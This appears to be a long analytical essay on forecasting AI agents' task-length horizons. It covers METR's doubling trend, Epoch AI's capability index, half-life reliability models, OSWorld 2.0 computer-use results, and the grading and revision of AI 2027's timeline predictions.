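Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If a is 2, a model 0.55 units above that point, about a year's progress, scores 75%. A second year brings the score to 90% and a third year to 96%, so the benchmark saturates while capability keeps rising at a steady rate.

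Epoch AI's researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because some models have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks, the researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if those two models have no benchmark in common. They don't need to time anyone, and they can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.

A capability of 2.65, GPT-5's score, doesn't tell an employer anything, however. To give the scale a meaning, the researchers matched it to METR's horizons and found that a simple formula fits fairly well (R² = 0.85):

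horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. It converts a gain of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) into a doubling of the horizon about every four months. At that rate, the best model in November 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5's release, should have had a horizon of about 38 hours, with a range of 24 to 66 hours that accounts only for uncertainty in the growth rate. This is very close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the conversion relies on METR's earlier data, but the forecast was much better than the seven-month trend would have given.

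The formula converts the paper's predicted capability for October 2028 into roughly 1,900 hours, which is about 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. The 17 weeks in its forecast therefore seem to be calendar weeks, including nights and weekends, so the forecast is more aggressive than it first appears.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale. According to Naam, about five points on that scale have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The horizon would therefore double every 4.3 months at the pace of reasoning models and every ten months at the pace of earlier models. The index doesn't show which rate will hold, so a forecast depends on the choice of period as much as it does with METR's chart.

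Anthropic uses a version of the index for its own models. METR investigated inside the company and found that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, so progress in the best models overall may have sped up less. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

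The gap Naam found between benchmark trends and work inside AI companies remains when many benchmarks are combined. On tasks from the companies' own staff, agents achieved 80% success only for task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. The combined index implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert who knows the code can be much faster, but Naam argues that this accounts for a factor of ten at most.

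Epoch AI also tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its index. The index is useful for comparing models and spotting changes in the pace of progress. To forecast when AI will gain a particular ability, forecasters still have to connect the index to tasks, and so far they have mostly used METR's data to do so.

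### How the 2025 extrapolation turned out

METR was right that the horizon would keep growing exponentially, but its seven-month doubling time was too long. In January 2026, Kwa estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold since METR published the method nine months earlier, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced a factor of 2.4. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have reached 3.3 hours a year later, in February 2026, which is below the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

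The table applies the extrapolation rule to the data available at two dates.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Predicted date of a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour in February 2025 | 7 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1 hour in February 2025 | 4 months | December 2026 |
| 5.3 hours in November 2025 | 196 days, the trend since 2019 | June 2027 |
| 5.3 hours in November 2025 | 131 days, the trend since 2023 | December 2026 |
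| 5.3 hours in November 2025 | 89 days, the trend since 2024 | August 2026 |

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, agents reached 40 hours by November 2026. That is more than a year earlier than a seven-month doubling time predicted, and a few months before the start of METR's range of two to four years. The average doubling time from February 2025 is then about four months, which is faster than METR's central estimate but within its broad range of one to four doublings a year.

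The new set of tasks makes the exact date uncertain but casts little doubt on the conclusion. The seven-month trend would have been right only if the best horizon in November 2026 were eight hours, a fifth of the reported figure. When METR last changed its tasks, the largest upward revision in its list was 55%, and an error of that size would move the date by only two or three months.

Forecasters who gave more weight to recent models would have done better. In March 2025 that would have been risky, because a trend based on a little over a year of data could easily have been a temporary spurt, especially as training methods had just changed. By January 2026, the case for the faster rate was much stronger. In April, Lee still used a doubling time of six or seven months, and expected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028.

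METR's written prediction is harder to grade than its curve. METR predicted that general-purpose agents would be capable of a wide range of week-long tasks. The 2026 result is a 50% chance of success, mostly on software tasks, and OpenAI's agents did far worse on the research tasks that its staff gave them. Reaching 40 hours on the chart didn't fulfil the prediction, but it may still come true, because METR's period for it runs until March 2029.

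The forecast for month-long tasks now also looks late. Kwa projected that the original trend would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in 2030. That is about two doublings from 40 hours. Agents would get there by mid-2027 at the current rate of 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028 even at seven months per doubling.

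## Whether the software trend applies to work on a screen

METR's trend comes almost entirely from software tasks, in which an agent reads text and types commands. An agent that works on a screen also has to find things in an image and click them accurately. In July 2025, METR therefore estimated time horizons for other kinds of task. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, wrote in a later note for METR that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

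### Shorter horizons, similar growth

METR applied its usual method to benchmarks that other groups had built. For each one, it needed the agents' results and some measure of how long the tasks take people. Few of these benchmarks were designed to measure human time, so the estimates are cruder than those for METR's own tasks.

OSWorld shows why the figure for computer use is so low. Its median task takes a person about two minutes, and in August 2025 the best model without an elaborate scaffold passed 43.9% of the tasks. If longer tasks are harder, that model's 50% horizon must have been near two minutes.

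*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper on AI agents that control robots, summarizes the study as finding that the horizons were short but growing at rates similar to those in software. The rates varied widely, however, in the study's preliminary figures. Horizons in mathematics contests had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months, while Tesla's self-driving software had improved only sixfold in three years, doubling every 14 months.

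Kwa gives poor perception as one cause of the gap between computer use and software. If agents mostly misread the screen, better vision could close much of the gap quickly, but it would last longer if they mostly lose track of what they are doing. The failures on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that perception mattered less by 2026, since agents there usually clicked well enough but forgot requirements and didn't check their work.

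### A dated forecast for computer use

METR (2026) lists a time horizon of 94 minutes on its original software tasks for OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of spring 2025. Dividing that by 40 gives a starting value of about 2.4 minutes for computer use, and dividing by 100 gives 56 seconds. Both are compatible with the OSWorld scores.

A natural target is 1.6 hours, the median time a skilled person needs for an OSWorld 2.0 workflow. This is almost the same as o3's time horizon on software tasks, so forecasting when computer use will reach it means estimating how many years computer use is behind software.

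| Gap with software | Horizon in July 2025 | Doublings needed | 1.6 hours, doubling every 4 months | 1.6 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 2.4 minutes | 5.4 | April 2027 | August 2028 |
| 100 times | 56 seconds | 6.7 | October 2027 | June 2029 |

An agent with a 50% horizon of 1.6 hours should complete about half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows. The best full completion rate rose from 20.6% in June 2026 to 41.7% at the start of September, so agents seemed to be approaching that level nearly eight months before the earliest date in the table.

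A four-month doubling time implied a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes by September. An agent with that horizon would complete 9% to 20% of workflows of median length if each doubling of task length halves its odds of success, as METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest. On the same assumption, a seven-month doubling time implied a success rate of only 4% to 9%. Even Snorkel AI's more cautious result of 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 is well above both ranges.

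That comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. The starting value came from short desktop tasks, while OSWorld 2.0 consists of professional workflows in which agents can do much of the work with code. GPT-5.5 did most of it that way, and to that extent its score reflects the software trend rather than progress at working on a screen. Anthropic's corrections to the tasks and grading also account for part of the rise to 41.7%. On the other hand, full completion is a stricter standard than that of most earlier computer-use tasks, which had only a single result to get right. The human times may also differ, since *OSWORLD 2.0* counts the active operating time of a skilled user, while METR times people who are new to the job.

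GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon was well under 45 minutes. A horizon that short is consistent with either doubling time.

Scores on the first OSWorld provide another check on the growth rate. In the year to August 2026, the best plain model's ratio of passes to failures rose almost eightfold. If doubling the length of a task halves that ratio, the rise equals about three doublings of the horizon, or one every four months. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and the benchmark's repairs and faulty tasks add error, but it is much closer to the recent software trend than to the original doubling time of seven months.

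### How reliable an agent is below its horizon

Few people would hand over a job at even odds. To estimate how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often, Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

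S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is its 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, which makes the horizon a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two days' work by carrying on.

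The length of task an agent can complete with probability p is

T_p = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Multiplying the horizon at a 50% success rate by 0.322 gives the horizon at 80%, and multiplying it by 0.0145 gives the horizon at 99%. A 16-hour horizon at 50% therefore implies about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. If the agent can't recover from a failed step, the chance of success doesn't depend on how finely the task is divided. An hour's work is equally likely to succeed whether it is treated as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones.

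The model also implies that if the horizon doubles every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. If the horizon doubles every four months, the delay for 99% is still two years. At that rate, a computer-use agent that reached 1.6 hours at 50% in April 2027 would reach that length at 80% around November 2027 and at 99% in the spring of 2029.

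### What later data did to the half-life

In 2025, Ord found that a curve assuming a constant failure rate matched METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But METR also reported that 80% horizons were generally about five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

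People didn't fit the model either. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that mixing strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

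Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, which should have given it an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The estimate was 27 minutes, lower than the 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model with a much shorter 50% horizon. A forecaster who saw the 50% horizon climb in late 2025 and assumed the 80% horizon was growing at the same pace would have been wrong, at least for these two models. But Kwa warns against reading too much into such figures, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers. Better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

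In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton had added a second number, k, to the model:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he examined. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the values cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved, while the value for people is about 0.37. Newer models fail less often at every stage, but their success rates still decline with task length in a different way from people's.

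The choice of curve matters little near a 50% success rate but a great deal near 99%. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The second has the slope implied by METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 4 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
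| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |

For tasks longer than the horizon, the correction raises the predicted chance of success. On a 32-hour task, the chance is 25% with a constant failure rate and 35% with a falling one.

METR's logistic curve fits the existing data slightly better than Hamilton's curve. Ord leans towards Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows how long the 99% horizon is. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Epoch AI judged about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks invalid, which is too many for such a measurement.

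The results on OSWorld 2.0 also fit a falling failure rate better than a constant one. Suppose that the workflows under 45 minutes typically take half an hour, and that an agent completes 22% of them. At a constant failure rate, it would complete 5% of the one-hour workflows and less than 1% of those that take 1.6 hours. About 70% of the workflows take more than an hour, yet Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14% to 18% of the whole set, depending on whether it could send several actions at once. However, some long workflows may be easy for agents, which would also raise the average completion rate.

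How a user can best delegate work to agents depends on which explanation is right. If agents fail mainly at the start of a job, the user can check on them early and then leave them alone. If the average mixes jobs that agents do easily with jobs they can't do, the user needs to know which kind a job is before handing it over.

### Messy tasks and whole results

Both the trend and the half-life describe tasks with a clear instruction and an automatic check. In its original study, METR found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, and much office work is of that kind.

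METR reports that performance drops substantially when scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a program can check. Even if every total in a spreadsheet is correct, a manager may send it back because the labels are wrong, a chart covers only half the figures, or nobody else could update it next month.

These findings come from software, but there is no obvious reason they would be weaker for work on a screen. Office documents exist to be read by other people, so if anything, automatic checks miss more of their quality. OSWorld 2.0 includes some of the messiness of real work but still grades mainly by script.

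A lower success rate on messy work does not necessarily change the rate of progress. If messiness always cut the horizon to a tenth, the horizon would still double on schedule, and every forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months at the four-month rate. Progress on messy work would be slower if the penalty grew over time. Kwa notes that developers train their models extensively on tasks with automatic checks. Agents may therefore improve faster on checkable screen work than on the rest of the job. To avoid overestimating ability at real work, a benchmark designer has to build tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on, which is hard.

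### When easy tasks stay hard

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. OSWorld 2.0 tests this by grouping its workflows by how long they take people and comparing the groups with the average partial score of five models. It calls a workflow hard for agents if that average is below 30%, and easy if it is above 70%.

| Time for a skilled person | Share hard for agents |
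|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Length clearly matters, and agents took more steps on longer workflows. But almost half of the short workflows were hard, and only 11.1% were easy. The designers attribute this to demands that people barely notice, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking whether an edited video came out right. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't reliably do either. They conclude that trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use, and that progress will also depend on abilities unrelated to task length.

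There is little evidence for that conclusion on short tasks. The published percentages match groups of 38, 61 and 9 workflows, which add up to the full 108. So the finding about tasks that are easy for people seems to rest on nine workflows, of which four were hard for agents and one was easy. The designers also chose situations that give agents trouble, such as moving pop-ups, which would probably be less common in a random sample of half-hour office jobs.

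Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty even in software. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid programming jobs, on which a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price ought to reflect the hours involved. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting difficulty against human time before applying horizons to a new domain. In their plot of METR's tasks, the increase in difficulty between a horizon of 4 minutes and one of 15 may be quite small, and computer-use agents had to cross that range after mid-2025. If work on a screen has the same easy stretch, a horizon could climb from 4 minutes to 15 with little improvement in the agent and then grow more slowly, so the quick progress of 2026 would be a poor guide to 2027.

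### How far the trend carries over

The best argument for extending the trend is that fast exponential growth also appears outside METR's tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction. Cybersecurity is also close to what METR tests, and agents do most of it in text, so these results are better evidence of fast growth in general than of fast growth in work on a screen.

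The same models do both software work and computer use, so a model that gets better at planning or noticing mistakes should improve at both. A model that programs better can also use code to avoid more of the clicking. Both old and new OSWorld results fit a doubling time of about four months or less.

However, the quick rise in scores on OSWorld 2.0 may be partly due to the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, as Kwa says of his own field. Scores on such a test will start low and, if the designers have judged well, climb steeply. A steep climb is therefore weaker evidence of progress on the many office tasks that weren't selected this way.

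The rate of growth therefore carries over to computer use better than the level does. A forecaster in July 2025 who applied the software horizon directly to computer use would have expected agents to handle 90-minute office jobs half the time immediately, which was more than a year too early. One who allowed for the 40- to 100-fold gap and used a four-month doubling time would have been only months too late. With a seven-month doubling time, METR's headline figure at the time, the same calculation gives 2028 or 2029, which already looks far too late.

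None of these dates applies to unsupervised work. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take 1.6 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about half an hour with a constant failure rate, or about 15 minutes with Hamilton's typical value of k. This 80% horizon would be even shorter on messy work that a manager inspects as a whole.

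## AI 2027's dated predictions and how they were graded

METR's trend was a main input to AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with his group, the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming by early 2027, uses the resulting agents to speed up AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. AI 2027 gives dates and numbers for the early steps, so readers could start checking them within months.

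### What the scenario predicted

In AI 2027's scenario for mid-2025, companies advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants. A user can ask an agent to order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, and it checks with the user before buying anything. The agents look impressive in selected examples but often bungle tasks, and companies struggle to find users for them.

The team expected these agents to score 65% on OSWorld, where OpenAI's agent Operator had scored 38%, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects, and OpenAI selected the Verified subset for reliability. The team predicted an OSWorld score of 80% for early 2026.

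The AI 2027 team considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms an AI company's best engineers at programming and is far faster and cheaper. Their median dates, by which they gave even odds of it arriving, were later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario, gives medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

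Readers discussing *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early review, pointed out that a scenario built from the most likely steps tends to predict events too early. Suppose a scenario has three steps, each with a 50% chance of taking six months, a 20% chance of taking four and a 30% chance of taking 18. If every step takes its most likely time, the scenario lasts 18 months. But the chance of finishing that soon is only 34% (0.7³), because a single slow step pushes the total past 18 months.

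### Which predictions came true on time

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-assistant agents that struggle to find users | Mid-2025 | Correct: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and few people used it |
| 65% on OSWorld | End of August 2025 | On the repaired test, 70% on 3 October with ten attempts per task; above 65% with one attempt by the end of December |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | End of August 2025 | 74.5% by the due date; 85% came roughly 10 to 12 months late |
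| 80% on OSWorld | Early 2026 | Reached on the repaired test in April or May 2026 |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at $18 billion | Late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |

In mid-July 2025, the best scores were 45.2% on OSWorld and 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The first assessment, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), suggested that both milestones might take twice as long as predicted, and that self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 if the rest of the scenario slipped in proportion. One of the scenario's authors mostly agreed, but explained that the team had meant "mid-2025" as the end of August and had never made this clear.

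By early October, the predictions looked much more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September, and a few days later an agent from Simular scored 70% on OSWorld. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the predictions were late by "weeks, not months".

The new OSWorld scores came from the repaired test, OSWorld-Verified, while the prediction referred to the original. One reader, who put the best score on the original at about 55.6%, calculated that progress had been 46% slower than predicted. The review's author replied that the repair hadn't made the test consistently easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% on the original to 36% on the repaired test, but Operator's fell from 38% to 31%.

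Taken literally, the prediction failed, because no agent is known to have scored 65% on the original test by the end of August. The repaired test is the better guide to what agents could do, since some of the original tasks no longer worked. A reasonable estimate based on the repaired test is that the milestone came between one and four months late, depending on whether ten attempts per task are allowed.

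The SWE-bench prediction missed by more. The 82% score came from running several attempts in parallel and using a scoring model to pick one. The best result on the benchmark's own leaderboard had stayed at about 75% since June, and even at the end of 2025, the best score was 81%. Readers also suspected that some of the gains came from memorization, because the benchmark dates from October 2023 and later models may have been trained on the solutions.

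### How to calculate a pace of progress

Kokotajlo's team wanted to know how fast the world was moving compared with the story. For each prediction, they estimated a pace of progress, which in the simplest case is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time it took in reality

Progress on OSWorld at first lagged behind AI 2027's forecast, then almost caught up. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65% about five months after publication. On the repaired version of the test, they took six months with ten attempts per task (83% of the predicted pace) and up to nine months with one attempt (about 56%). AI 2027 also predicted a score of 80% by "early 2026". If that means the end of April, the predicted time was 13 months, and agents took at most 14, which is at least 93% of the predicted pace.

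To turn a pace into a new date, the team stretches the timeline from the day of publication:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's speed, this would take 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, until around August 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. At that speed, coding automation would arrive in December 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

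The method stretches the whole timeline by one factor, and its weakest part is the assumption that the later steps will be late in the same proportion as the early ones. The predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends, whereas the story's events in 2027 depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research. If that speed-up doesn't come, the early scores are little help in predicting when the later steps will happen.

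### How the choice of measures changes the result

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because computing power had grown mostly on schedule. They preferred the category average because they were most uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing would produce. That reason is sensible, but the choice can shift the forecast by 11 months. A pace of 58% puts coding automation in April 2028, and 84% puts it in May 2027.

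The measured progress also depends on the starting score. Lifland and Kokotajlo took 72% as the SWE-bench score at publication, so the best model had covered only 2.5 of the 13 points to 85%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* started from about 65%, the best leaderboard score in March 2025, which meant the same model had covered almost half of the gain.

The result for time horizons depended on the version of the forecast. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 66% of the pace in a graph the AI 2027 team had originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.

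That run also reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. The best 50% horizon was about one working week in November, and 80% horizons are typically about a fifth as long, so the actual figure is probably nearer one working day, about four doublings short of the forecast.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, which puts coding automation between March and October 2027. Part of the rise came from removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, rather than from faster progress.

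The biggest miss in the August grading was public awareness of AI, which had not risen as predicted, according to the survey the team used. Discussing the update, a team member said they perhaps should have left this prediction out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace further. The scenario also predicted that China's government would combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this.

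### The original forecasting model and its critics

The team supported the 2027 date with two models. One extended METR's trend, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for what the benchmark leaves out. For example, Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks and six for working without ready-made tests.

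Both models used the forecasters' judgment where data was lacking. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth in the horizon would be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In that case, they assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the previous one.

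This assumption makes a large difference. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work, about 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, which leads to spring 2031. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months

which leads to spring 2028, before counting any help from AI in research.

In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* showed that this curve's doubling time shrinks so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, wherever it starts. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the ten-year horizon by only about eight months. Because the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today, measurements of today's AI can't support it much.

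titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, also objected that the team had treated the 10% figure as certain and had little evidence for it. A recent acceleration might be a temporary bump, or a move to a faster but still steady exponential. Another objection concerned the use of the recent doubling time instead of the long-term one. The team's choice has held up well here, since METR's horizon has doubled about every four months since then.

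Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland (2025) conceded several mistakes and awarded titotal $500. He agreed that the graph they had shared didn't represent a typical run of the model, and withdrew one of the arguments for superexponential growth. But he still defended the idea of superexponential growth, arguing that an AI that can do a 100-year project probably needs little extra skill to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day projects to ten-day ones may be much harder. He also thought forecasters have to estimate important factors even without data, and called the model the "least bad" available.

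One reader of the reply complained that the technical details looked like free parameters adjusted to fit the authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do that, but agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

The team later found a coding error that overstated how much early AI systems would speed up research. In one example, a system halfway to a superhuman coder should have made progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code gave 3.06. The error alone had moved the median forecast about nine months too early.

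### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a new model, *AI Futures Model*. It still used METR's trend to estimate how capable an AI must be to take over coding. It then simulated how computing power, staff and AI's own help would change the speed of progress, and added later stages in which AI learns to choose research directions and improve itself.

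With Lifland's typical settings, the new model predicted superhuman coders in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old trend-based model. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. Updated estimates of other quantities, mainly related to time horizons, added the last year. The forecast thus changed mostly because the team corrected its reasoning, and only slightly because of events in 2025.

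The table shows median forecasts of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
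| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some newspapers exaggerated the delay in January 2026 by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again in April. It now focused on an "Automated Coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's new tasks and newer models, they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5.

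Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months, so roughly a third of his total change came from a change of opinion about what the new data meant.

### Why the team turned to coding speed-up

By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Thomas Kwa pointed out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing only the AI Futures Model's assumption about whether each doubling gets easier could move its forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

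A speed-up has a clearer target. The simple version of the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where u is how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028.

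Measuring the present speed-up is the hard part. METR has tried with controlled trials that compare how long developers take on tasks with and without AI. In its first trial, which used AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo cited this result when they lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

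A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in April 2026. The table applies Kokotajlo's other two estimates to each of these figures.

| Speed-up assumed for August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
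| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

The trials measure actual working time, which makes them better evidence than surveys of how productive people feel. But they involved different developers and, in the first trial, much older tools, so they can't establish the figure for AI companies in August 2026.

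The growth rate is even less certain. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that u − 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure was a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

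The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which gave dates for the Automated Coder similar to those from coding speed-up and time horizons. Kokotajlo saw the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple speed-up model before setting his own numbers.

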